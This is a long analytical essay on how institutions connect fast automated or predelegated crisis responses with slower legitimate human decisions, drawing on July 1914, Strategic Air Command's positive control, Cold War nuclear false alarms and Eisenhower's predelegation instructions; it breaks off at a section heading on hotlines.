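# Institutions that connect fast automated responses with slow legitimate human decisions in crises

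## The problem, and how it appeared in July 1914

In a crisis, governments and markets act at two different speeds. Machines and standing orders start some responses within milliseconds or minutes. Cabinets, legislatures, central-bank committees and diplomats make the decisions that settle how the crisis ends (whether to fight, whose debts to guarantee, what to concede), and they need at least hours, more often days or weeks. Over the last century, states and markets have built institutions to connect the two. Air forces sent bombers out on warning with orders to turn back unless a further order came. Governments installed direct lines between capitals, stock exchanges adopted rules that halt trading after a steep fall, and central banks opened lending facilities on published terms. Researchers and officials now propose similar arrangements for AI trading systems and autonomous weapons.

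An *automated response* is an action that follows a trigger by machine or fixed rule, with no new human decision at that moment. A mobilisation plan that sets thousands of trains moving once a telegram goes out comes close, even without a computer. A *legitimate decision* is made by people who have the authority to make it and are accountable to others for it. The usual way to connect the two is *predelegation*, in which someone with authority gives it in advance to a subordinate, an agency or a machine, to act when stated conditions hold.

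A trading program can react to a price change in well under a millisecond. A ship's air-defence system in automatic mode fires within seconds, because a low-flying missile may arrive a minute or less after it appears over the horizon. The US central bank's rate-setting committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year, though it can confer by telephone at short notice. The UN Security Council can meet within hours of a request, but passing a resolution can take longer, and any permanent member can veto it. A week is fast for a legislature to draft and pass an emergency bill. A week is also about 600 million times as long as a millisecond, so making human decisions somewhat faster will not close the gap with automated responses.

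### Why neither speed nor deliberation is enough

In *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 essay for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala points out that diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow by design, to leave room for weighing consequences and building legitimacy. He worries about a loop that leaves no such room. Suppose one state's AI system puts the chance of an attack at 70% and shifts to a defensive posture. The other state's system detects the shift, classifies it as preparation for an attack and responds in kind, which raises the first system's estimate even though neither state has attacked. The 70% is only an illustration, but the loop requires only two systems that react to each other faster than anyone can check the premise. Interacting trading programs have already produced a financial version, the flash crash, and people who fear a military one call it a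 flash war.

Relying on deliberation alone fails because it is too slow. A missile can land before officials meet, and a committee that meets on Thursday can't help a bank that runs out of cash on Tuesday. Marwala acknowledges this, writing that against a hypersonic missile even a three-second wait for a distant server can be critical. He proposes adding friction selectively, through limits on how fast models may update without human oversight, records that auditors can read later, and human checks in the gravest scenarios. That seems right, but it leaves open which actions can safely be delayed.

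Predelegation avoids the delay by moving the legitimate decision to an earlier date. The cost is that the people who give the authority don't yet know which crisis they are giving it for. Four questions help to tell a sound arrangement from a dangerous one:

- Who authorised the fast act beforehand, and did they understand what they were authorising?
- What triggers it? A measured threshold is hard to argue with but may measure the wrong thing, while a person's judgment adapts to circumstances and also bends under pressure.
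- Can anyone undo it, and for how long does that stay possible?
- Who answers for it afterwards?

The outbreak of the First World War is the most often cited example of what happens when the answers are bad. It is unusually instructive because armies and financial markets went through the same fortnight with very different results.

### Armies and markets, 23 July to 6 August 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. The Austrian government held Serbia responsible and sent it an ultimatum on 23 July, almost four weeks later. Germany backed Austria, while Russia backed Serbia. France was Russia's ally, and Britain had looser ties to France and Russia.

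Each continental army had a mobilisation plan: reservists would report to depots, and trains would carry them to the frontier on schedules that staff officers had worked out years ahead. Preparations went beyond the railways. HistoryNet reports that the British War Office had arranged two years earlier to take over Oxford University's Examination Schools. Germany's Schlieffen Plan depended on mobilising faster than Russia. Germany would leave its eastern border thinly defended, send most of its army against France, and turn east before the Russians were ready. The plan would not work if Russia got a head start. Herwig (2011) explains in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* that France and Russia, as allies, had each promised to mobilise if any member of the opposing alliance did.

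London's markets were also tightly coupled, although nobody had planned it. Bank Underground's *The Great War and the Bank of England as Market Maker* (2019) describes two that were central to world finance, the Stock Exchange and the money market in bills of exchange (written promises to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date, which financed much of international trade). Participants in both relied on short-term funding from commercial banks. When banks want such money back quickly, borrowers have to sell whatever they can, which pushes prices down and makes the banks more anxious to be repaid.

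Investors began selling on 24 July, when news of the ultimatum reached them. NatWest Group's *August 1914* recounts that as each continental market seized up or closed, investors took their orders to the nearest one still open. Each closure therefore protected one exchange but added to the selling at the next, and London received the orders the others had turned away. The contemporary account *War and Lombard Street* describes the London Stock Exchange as close to panic by Saturday 25 July.

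Over those same two days the Russian government secretly decided on military measures short of mobilisation, which would make later mobilisation faster. The historian Marc Trachtenberg treats these decisions as central in his contribution to *New Light on 1914?*, by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017). Russian planners wanted to get as far as possible before Germany responded. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy in the meantime. German intelligence noticed the measures anyway. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, warned his government that the military situation was becoming less favourable by the day. Austria declared war on Serbia that same day and began shelling Belgrade, the Serbian capital, the next day.

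Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia communicated directly during the crisis. They were cousins who wrote to each other in English, as "Willy" and "Nicky". Daily Kos' *WWI The Death of Peace XVI Emperors Talk Men March* quotes some of the main lines from their messages. Early on 29 July the Tsar begged Wilhelm to restrain Austria, and warned that he would soon be "overwhelmed by the pressure forced upon me". Wilhelm was already writing to him, so the two messages crossed. The next day Wilhelm told Nicholas that the whole weight of the decision lay on the Tsar's shoulders.

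The fast exchange of telegrams between Wilhelm and Nicholas, who both had authority, stopped Russia's general mobilisation for somewhat less than a day. *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* records that Nicholas issued, withdrew and then reissued orders to mobilise. On the evening of 29 July, after a telegram from Wilhelm, he withdrew the order for general mobilisation and allowed a partial mobilisation against Austria alone. Nicholas's generals then told him that a partial call-up would wreck the railway schedule for a full one, which they expected to need, and on the afternoon of 30 July he gave way. General Ianushkevich, the chief of staff, had said that once he had the order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again.

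On 28 July Wilhelm read Serbia's conciliatory reply to the ultimatum and concluded that Austria no longer had grounds for war. As a political way out, he proposed that the Austrian army occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and stop there, holding the city as a pledge while the powers negotiated. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, suggested much the same idea a day later. The "halt in Belgrade", as it is known, was rather well designed, because it set a limit on the use of force that every government could observe for itself. But the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, still thought Russia was bluffing, and he passed the proposal to Vienna late and in a weakened form.

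German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg changed course when he learned of the Russian partial mobilisation on 29 July. At three in the morning on the 30th, he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution and refused to let Vienna drag Germany "into a world conflagration". Emperor Franz Joseph answered that mediation came too late, since Russia had mobilised and operations against Serbia were under way. (Austria's invasion of Serbia did not begin until 12 August.) By 31 July, Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they turned down a reasonable German proposal. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thought that Grey had probably not yet drafted that telegram when Berlin heard of the Russian general mobilisation, and that it would have been decisive six or seven days earlier.

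Grey wrote in 1915 that an international conference could have settled the outstanding points in under a fortnight. That may be optimistic, but it serves as an estimate of how long the slow process needed. About two and a half days passed between Bethmann's telegram at 3 a.m. on 30 July and the German mobilisation order on the afternoon of 1 August. The original quarrel, between Austria and Serbia, allowed nearly a fortnight, judging by when Austria was able to invade, but time ran out sooner because of the Russian and German railways.

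The London Stock Exchange closed on the morning of Friday 31 July, less than an hour before trading was due to start. It had not closed since its establishment in 1801, according to the London Review of Books' *Saving the City*. New York closed later the same day. According to City A.M.'s *Lights out for darker skies*, the Bank of England raised its lending rate, Bank Rate, from 3% to 4% on the Thursday, 8% on the Friday and 10% on the Saturday, while people queued outside the Bank to change notes into gold. The rate went to 10% partly out of habit, because in the panics of 1857 and 1866 the Treasury had required a rate that high as a condition for letting the Bank issue notes beyond the legal limit.

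That Friday night Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising. No answer came, and on Saturday afternoon Wilhelm signed the order to mobilise. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, gives the text, which Bethmann countersigned. The army and navy were to make ready "in accordance with the mobilization plans", with 2 August as the first day. Nicholas had meanwhile telegraphed that it was "technically impossible" to stop Russia's preparations, but he gave his word that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks went on, and he asked Wilhelm for the same guarantee. Russia could perhaps have kept that promise, because its army could stay fully mobilised on its own side of the border. Germany's plan had no point at which its mobilised army could wait, and German troops entered Belgium within three days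 of the order.

After the signing, a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack in the west. Wilhelm, delighted, told Moltke to send the entire army east against Russia. By his own later account, Moltke replied that this was impossible because deploying a million men took a full year's work and could not be improvised, and the result would be a disorderly crowd without supplies. The year before, the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a main deployment in the east, so it had no second timetable to switch to. General von Staab, a railway specialist on the staff, took offence at Moltke's answer and published a book after the war to show that the railways could have managed it. Paul Ham, in *War by train timetable*, likewise judges that stopping the trains would have been hard but not technically impossible.

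That evening Wilhelm did manage to hold back a division that was about to enter Luxembourg. It waited until London's offer turned out to be a misunderstanding and he told Moltke to do as he liked. Part of the mobilization was therefore still reversible some hours after the order. Wilhelm had the authority to decide, but he relied on Moltke's expertise and could not check what Moltke told him about the rest, and Moltke had a strong preference about the answer.

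On Sunday 2 August, the first day of the German mobilization timetable, King George V issued a proclamation that let debtors postpone payment on bills of exchange for a month. Parliament confirmed it by statute the next day, and a general moratorium on debts followed on 6 August. The Stock Exchange stayed shut for five months.

### Who had authority, and who answered for it

On the first of the four questions, the armies do better than one might expect. Herwig reviews the constitutions of 1914 and finds that every state he examines had formal or informal procedures for deciding on war. In Russia, the Tsar alone declared war. The German emperor needed the consent of the upper house and his chancellor's countersignature, and in Britain the decision required a majority in the Cabinet. In each country, between five and about a dozen people made the decision, and most of them had the legal authority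 to do so. The French case is less clear. The constitution required both chambers to consent before a declaration of war, but the Chamber of Deputies was in summer recess, and the government argued that it needed no vote because Germany had attacked first.

The people in charge lacked a shared understanding of the triggers. Civilian ministers mostly kept diplomatic agreements from the soldiers. Herwig reports that Italy's chief of staff did not know the terms of his own country's alliance, and as late as April 1914 he was offering Austria troops for a war that Italy then stayed out of. Political leaders were also ignorant of military plans. Wilhelm discovered on 1 August that Germany's leaders had formally authorised a plan without knowing that it allowed deployment in only one direction.

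London's financial authorities had almost the opposite problem. Oxford University Press says on its blog that nobody had planned for such a crisis before the war. *War Finance (Great Britain and Ireland)*, on 1914-1918-online, records that the big commercial banks had pressed for a larger gold reserve because they thought war would expose Britain. But no one had written down who would close what, or when. The Stock Exchange's committee closed the Exchange on its own judgment an hour before it was due to open, and the government imposed the moratorium a day before it had statutory authority to do so. Preparation was poor, but ministers could extend, narrow or end a moratorium as they learned more, and the legislature took up the matter within a day.

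The belligerents never agreed on who should be held responsible for mobilisation. Germany published the emperors' telegrams almost at once in *The German White-Book* (1914), with a subtitle about how "Russia and her Ruler" had betrayed Germany's confidence and so caused the war. The emperors had used this private channel to try to prevent a war, and Germany now used their telegrams as evidence of who began it. The Versailles treaty of 1919 then blamed Germany. Historians have argued about responsibility for the war ever since, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived.

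### Did the timetables cause the war?

The usual lesson of July 1914 comes from the British historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Bruno Derrick takes this sentence as his starting point in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. Taylor argued, roughly, that each general staff had a plan too detailed to alter at short notice, and that each plan assumed the slower side would lose. On this account, one state's mobilisation forced the next state's, and because the German plan led directly into an invasion, the first full mobilisation by a great power was enough to produce a general war. RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) summarises the claim as an automatic process in which military plans took decision-making largely out of politicians' hands.

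The scene between Wilhelm and Moltke fits Taylor's account very well, and so does the advice Nicholas got about partial mobilisation. Earlier crises fit it less well. The European powers had gone through crises in 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 without a great-power war, under conditions that *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (Levy and Mulligan, 2021) calls similar. Armies had railway schedules then too, so the schedules can't by themselves explain why only the 1914 crisis escalated.

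The penalty for being slow was also partly imaginary. Van Evera (1984) shows that Europeans increasingly believed attackers had the advantage and wars would be short, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways all helped the defender. If he is right, a government that waited a few days would have lost much less than its generals feared. The time pressure was real because everybody acted on it, but a better understanding of warfare would have reduced it.

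Trachtenberg raised a more fundamental objection in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990–91). He argued that political leaders had not lost control to their generals, but ordered general mobilisation knowing that it meant war. His 2017 essay supplies much of the evidence. The Russian ministers tried to keep their early measures secret, though they could have taken them openly if they had thought them harmless. On 29 July Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. On 30 July France advised Russia to announce that it was slowing its preparations, but to continue them. Such efforts to manage appearances would be unusual among leaders who had lost control of events.

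Trachtenberg's position is more qualified than the standard summary of the dispute suggests. He calls it "a powerful argument", and a largely correct one, that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process that might otherwise have reached agreement. His reservation is that the process began because of the same danger that ended it. Bethmann turned towards a settlement only when he learned that Russia was mobilising, and Grey made serious offers only when war was close. Trachtenberg draws here on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described Cold War crises as competitions in risk-taking, in which a military step persuades an opponent that you are serious because it might end in disaster.

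Two other contributors to the same forum think that even this gives too much weight to sequence. Dale Copeland holds that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong within a few years, which would make the exact order of the mobilisations a distraction. Stephen Schuker reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Herwig agrees that there was no "slide", and his evidence includes the fact that Nicholas and Wilhelm each said no to war in the middle of the crisis before advisers talked them round. These were human choices, but they also fit a system that goes ahead by default, in which anyone who wants to stop has to keep winning the argument.

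One reasonable reading is that escalation in 1914 was more automatic for some governments than for others. The Russian ministers had a choice about general mobilisation, and they debated it, decided on it, reversed the decision and then decided on it again. After that, the response of Germany's leaders was much closer to automatic, partly because their own general staff had kept only a single plan. Levy concludes, in terms both camps could probably accept, that leaders had some room to manoeuvre but not much, and that it shrank as the crisis went on.

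### What each account implies for institutions

If Taylor is right, the remedy is to change the plan. An army needs more than one timetable, and at least one stage at which it can stand fully mobilised without attacking. Someone must be able to cancel the order up to a known moment, through a channel that a general cannot disable by breaking a telephone. Political leaders must see the plan beforehand and have it checked by someone other than its author. In Berlin and St Petersburg, both emperors were told that what they asked for was "technically impossible", and neither could test the claim.

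If Trachtenberg is right, those repairs would have helped less. The leaders did little in the month after the assassination. He finds it astonishing how little attention any government gave to how Austria could get satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereignty. More hours at the end would have done little for governments that had not begun to think about the terms of a settlement. They needed to be called to negotiate earlier, and they needed a trustworthy way to learn what the other side's army was doing. The emperors' telegrams travelled fast enough, but Wilhelm had no reason to believe the tsar's while his own intelligence officers were reporting Russian preparations that Russia's foreign minister denied.

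If Trachtenberg is right that risk brings governments to negotiate, a brake that everyone trusts completely makes threats less risky, so leaders may make more of them and settle later. Given what happened in 1914, a brake is probably still worth including, but this problem suggests that governments should be required to use the pause, for example by holding a meeting before it ends.

If Copeland is right, hardly any of this would have mattered, because a government that wants war will not use the extra time to avoid it. An institution can at most make the government's choice visible while others can still respond.

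The London moratorium could work because one authority imposed it on every debtor and creditor in the country at the same moment, so nobody lost by complying. No such authority existed across borders, so when one exchange closed on its own, its sellers moved to the next. The armies also had no common authority that could impose a pause. A general staff that paused alone would have given its opponent a lead of several days, and because each side hid its preparations, neither could have confirmed that the other had paused too.

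## Bombers launched on warning and held for a further order

In the late 1950s the generals who ran US Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, wanted to launch early because a surprise attack could destroy parked bombers before anyone in Washington made a decision. The general staffs of 1914 had been under much the same pressure. The SAC generals chose to have bombers take off on warning but turn back unless someone ordered them on. This was the opposite of Germany's default in 1914, when troops kept moving towards Belgium unless someone stopped them.

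The Air Force first called this procedure "fail-safe" and soon renamed it *positive control*. The reasoning appears in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret paper of March 1958. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, told his fellow service chiefs that warning was poor, that decisions took too long and that nobody had authority to launch the bombers on alert. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a magazine report from the same year, goes through the steps:

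1. Radar picks up objects that nobody can identify, and SAC declares an alert.
2. SAC's commander or a deputy chooses one of scores of prepared war plans and sends it to any or all of about 70 bases.
3. The alert crews take off towards their targets. Each mission has its own fail-safe point somewhere along the route.
4. SAC tries to find out whether the attack is real. If it isn't, SAC recalls the bombers, most likely long before they reach that point.
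5. A crew that reaches the point without a coded order to continue turns round and flies home.
6. A crew that does receive the order checks it with its base, cross-checks the message and the radio frequency in case an enemy sent it, and waits for a further order that confirms it.

Only the president, or a group of senior officials in Washington if he was unable to act, could give the order to attack. According to Time, SAC could reverse even that order until the bombs fell.

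Positive control separates the decision to launch bombers from the decision to attack. An officer can order takeoff on weak evidence because it is fast and reversible. The order to attack is irreversible, so it waits for the president, who can use the bombers' flying time to the fail-safe point to decide. Crews that receive no further order turn back, which protects against a radio failure starting a war but can also keep a bomber from attacking when the president has ordered it to. In White's tests the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, and he expected to get close to 100%.

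White saw that none of this would work for ballistic missiles. He expected the new warning radars to pick up false targets, and nobody could call a missile back after a false alarm. He was right about the radars. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts that on 5 October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles, and that officers later worked out it had detected the moon rising over Norway. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive and has no crew to wait for a second order. Engineers could add a radio command to destroy it in flight, but an enemy who learned the code could then disarm the whole force. So the president has to decide before launch, in whatever remains of the half hour.

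White informed the Joint Chiefs that he had already instructed SAC, on 1 March, to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency. A month later, President Dwight Eisenhower asked whether bombers under positive control could circle at their fail-safe points before turning back. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council* records the reply that Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, gave in late May. War planners had used each aircraft's full range to cover as many targets as possible, so only a small percentage had enough fuel to circle while the president decided.

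### How the flights looked from Moscow

White wrote that launching on a false alarm could be done "without the slightest risk", which could be true only if the Soviet Union didn't react. Eisenhower seems to have been less sure. In March 1958, while his government was dealing with a complaint about an overflight, he said that his military advisers had pressed him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving towards the United States. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the episode, he worried that Soviet leaders might think the same way and mistake an American overflight for the start of a nuclear war.

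On 18 April the Soviet government asked the UN Security Council to stop nuclear-armed American bombers from flying towards the Soviet Union's frontiers. The complaint was provoked by a report in which the president of the news agency United Press described an imaginary SAC mission, and Moscow used the report as its evidence. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*, Christian Herter of the State Department describes President Eisenhower's "real distress" that the Pentagon had apparently approved releases that led to the protest. Herter then found that the whole concept of the flights had been public since November 1957.

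The United States denied the charge on the narrow ground, according to Time, that no bomber launched because of an unidentified radar blip had ever reached its fail-safe point. Time also reported that SAC had put alert crews in the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 so that they would show up on Soviet radar. Crews on a scramble never knew whether it was a test, Time said, and Soviet radar operators could hardly have known either.

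In *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, the State Department's Walmsley preferred to end the debate without a resolution, but he drafted some resolutions in reserve, partly to "seize the initiative and turn pressure upon the USSR". One proposed a northern zone where ground and air inspectors would guard against surprise attack. He assumed there was no time to separate this idea from a larger disarmament package, because that would require a new decision in Washington and talks with several allies. Within two weeks, the United States had put an Arctic inspection zone to the vote.

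The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records how the dispute ended on 2 May. Ten members voted for the American draft, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet draft, which called on the United States to stop the flights and recommended an early summit, got one vote, with nine against and Sweden abstaining. The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, said the Soviets wanted to keep American bombers on the ground as "sitting ducks". Arkady Sobolev, for the Soviet Union, replied that the Americans had known the result beforehand and wanted only propaganda. Both had a point. Grounding the bombers would have made them vulnerable again, and the inspection zone dealt better with the actual danger, that one side might mistake the other's precaution for an attack. But neither government gained a means of checking, and the two capitals had no direct line until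 the hotline of 1963.

Later that month Quarles told the National Security Council that the Joint Chiefs expected no Soviet reaction to positive-control launches, because Soviet radar would not detect them as such. US officials expected the Soviets to plan their own flights with the same care. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, saw no need for a formal estimate of how the Soviets might respond. The discussion was surprisingly relaxed, given that the US government had just spent two weeks at the UN answering the Soviet response.

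### Palomares and Thule

SAC partly solved the fuel problem by keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times and refuelling them in flight. Burr (2010) describes the first trial, which ran from September to December 1958 out of Loring Air Force Base in Maine, over Canada and Greenland. Crews heard frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and a different kind of message would have committed them to combat. Canada approved four overflights a day. American officials never asked Denmark, which governed Greenland, for approval because they thought earlier understandings already covered the flights.

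Burr also points out how much the system relied on trust. Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, wrote that no electronic lock prevented a B-52 crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Positive control was a rule that trained people followed, with no physical barrier to enforce it.

Airborne alert ended after two crashes. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosive in two bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took nearly three months to recover a third bomb from the sea. In January 1968 a cabin fire forced a crew to abandon another B-52, which crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland and contaminated the area. Neither crash set off a nuclear explosion. Danish officials had gradually learned what the bombers carried but had avoided making an issue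 of it until the Thule crash.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the accident at Thule could have been worse. The bomber was there partly to watch the base's missile-warning radar, so that SAC would know if an attack destroyed it. If the plane had crashed into the radar, SAC would have lost both at once, which would have looked roughly like a Soviet strike.

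These accidents show that take-off was only partly reversible. SAC could recall its bombers, but each flight with live weapons carried a small chance of an irreversible disaster, and SAC made a great many such flights.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

After 1968 the bombers waited on the ground again, and their crews relied on satellites and radar to give them time to escape. A 1980 Pentagon background note, published by the National Security Archive, explains that SAC might alert its crews or start engines as a precaution when a suspicious track persisted. Duty officers dismissed most tracks quickly in a telephone conference. More serious cases went to a Threat Assessment Conference of senior officers, and the next level, a Missile Attack Conference, would bring in the president. The Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*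 describes a Threat Assessment Conference held on 3 October 1979, after a radar in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile.

A much more convincing alarm came five weeks later, shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November. Computers at the air-defence command NORAD, the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland all showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The three displays matched because they drew on the same source. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating an attack, and the warning system distributed it across the command network.

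Minuteman missile crews then received a preliminary warning, and ten interceptors took off from three bases. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked with the radar stations, an independent source, which reported no missiles. Their check ended the alarm after about six minutes, well before anyone had to consider launching missiles.

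The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that one component in NORAD's computer system had produced three false warnings in two weeks. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour, and B-52 crews started their engines. Technicians then changed the software so that it would recognise the error if it recurred, but on 6 June the change failed to identify it immediately. (The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* adds that NORAD had recreated the conditions on purpose, to find the fault.)

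On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that a cancellation can spread more slowly than the alarm. In a crisis, Soviet observers might have seen an American command plane take off for no apparent reason.

Accounts differ on the date of a well-known night call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He was told of an attack and was about to wake the president when he learned that the report was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* connects the call with November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when NORAD's computers were reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. A night call fits June better, since the November alarm began in the morning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023),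 a reconstruction from the declassified papers, also notes discrepancies between the sources.

An opinion piece on Warrior Maven argues that talk of a near miss with war is greatly exaggerated, because the Senate's investigation found that no Missile Attack Conference had ever convened. Brown admitted that the automated parts of the system would occasionally mislead people but, as Time quotes him, similarly saw "no chance" of "irretrievable actions" based on ambiguous computer data. The record mostly supports him about the United States, where precautionary steps were taken within minutes but irreversible ones waited for human decisions.

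I would put less weight on "no chance" than Brown did, because both alarms came when there was no crisis and officers had reason to be sceptical. His assurance also didn't cover what the other side might do if it saw the precautions. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret message about the "tremendous danger" of such errors. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained that he was disturbed by the "complacency" in the handling of false alerts.

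On 20 June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an investigation of the false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980) delivered their findings on 9 October in secret and public versions of *Report on Recent False Alerts*.

### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

In the best-known false alarm, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm because he distrusted the new equipment and thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

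Accounts differ on what he did next. According to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, he disobeyed orders by keeping the alert from his superiors, which prevented them from setting retaliation in motion. In later interviews, Petrov said he called headquarters and reported a malfunction. People also dispute how much depended on him. Russia's mission to the UN stated in 2006 that no decision to launch could have rested on a single source of data, and Soviet ground radars would have shown within minutes that nothing was coming. A government has obvious reasons to say this, but it is plausible. Petrov probably spared his superiors a frightening quarter of an hour in a very tense year. Nobody knows what they would have done in that time, so we can't say whether he prevented a war.

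Defense One concludes that a person in the chain can act as a "human circuit breaker". Petrov did act as one, but he did so because he thought the machine was unreliable. An officer whose system had been right for ten years might well have believed it.

### Eisenhower's secret instructions

Positive control required the irreversible order to come from Washington, so it depended on somebody there being alive and within reach. Eisenhower planned in secret for the case where nobody was. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (1956), quoted in Wellerstein (2020), left it to the president to determine any authorisation "given in advance". Eisenhower signed such an authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. These were the most extreme form of predelegation, because they covered the use of nuclear weapons.

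The declassified documents show different rules for different targets. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to fire, without consulting the president. If Soviet forces attacked the United States or its troops abroad, a senior commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president first, as far as he could while preserving his command. If he failed and the United States itself was under attack, SAC's commander had instructions to strike Soviet territory. After an attack on American forces overseas, a commander could use nuclear weapons on the attackers but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive reads this as an attempt to stop a battle in Europe from becoming a general war, though nobody knows whether Moscow would have respected the distinction.

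*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) shows that Eisenhower tightened the text over two years so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that delegating to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". He also had the deputy secretary of defense meet the commanders to make sure they understood the instructions in the same way. The authority lapsed once a commander could reach the president or his successor. But the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad, so a commander in Europe whose troops were being overrun by tanks could have used nuclear weapons first, on his own authority.

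A February 1957 draft of the instructions, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, required a commander to use no more weapons than necessary and to report to the president immediately afterwards. Commanders were accountable to almost nobody but the president, and the instructions applied mainly when the president might be dead. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Allies might have been the first to suffer the consequences of the policy, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that if they learned of it, they would restrict the weapons or even expel American forces.

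Voters didn't get a say either. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, raised the subject, and President Lyndon Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had approved essentially the same instructions that March. His adviser McGeorge Bundy suggested a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. A historian mentioned the instructions in print in 1983. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* announced the first documentary proof in 1998, 29 years after Eisenhower's death.

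The case for predelegation is that without it an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing one person. That is a serious argument, but it doesn't justify so much secrecy, because predelegation doesn't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. Eisenhower could have told congressional leaders that standing instructions existed without revealing their exact terms.

### Automation that adds time

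Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that whether automation shortens the time for decision depends on where in the chain it is used. Automation that processes sensor data sooner, or carries an order faster, can give leaders more time to think. The end of airborne alert supports their argument. According to the Pentagon's 1980 note, warning had become good enough for bombers on the ground to escape an attack. Better sensors and computers had therefore removed the need to fly hydrogen bombs over Spain and Greenland.

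The same computers then produced the false alarms, a drawback Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge. Automated systems that follow fixed rules cope badly with situations their designers didn't foresee. In a crisis, people may also defer to the system instead of using their own judgment, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Ten extra minutes do little to help an officer who mistakes a training tape for a real attack unless he can check a second source, as NORAD's officers did when they called the radar stations.

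Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most fear losing their ability to retaliate to accept the riskiest automation. SAC had that fear in 1958, and White responded by making take-off automatic while leaving the attack order to the president. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders likewise affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A state with only vulnerable missiles would find it harder to copy White's automatic take-off, because it has nothing it can launch on warning and call back.

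## Hotlines, rules for encounters at sea, and risk reduction centres

Governments cannot recall a missile after firing it, so they have to clear up any mistake before either side fires. In October 1962, the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba and the US Navy was blockading the island. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, were trying to clear up misunderstandings through embassies, coded telegrams and radio news. A letter between them could take half a day to arrive.

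### Half a day for a letter

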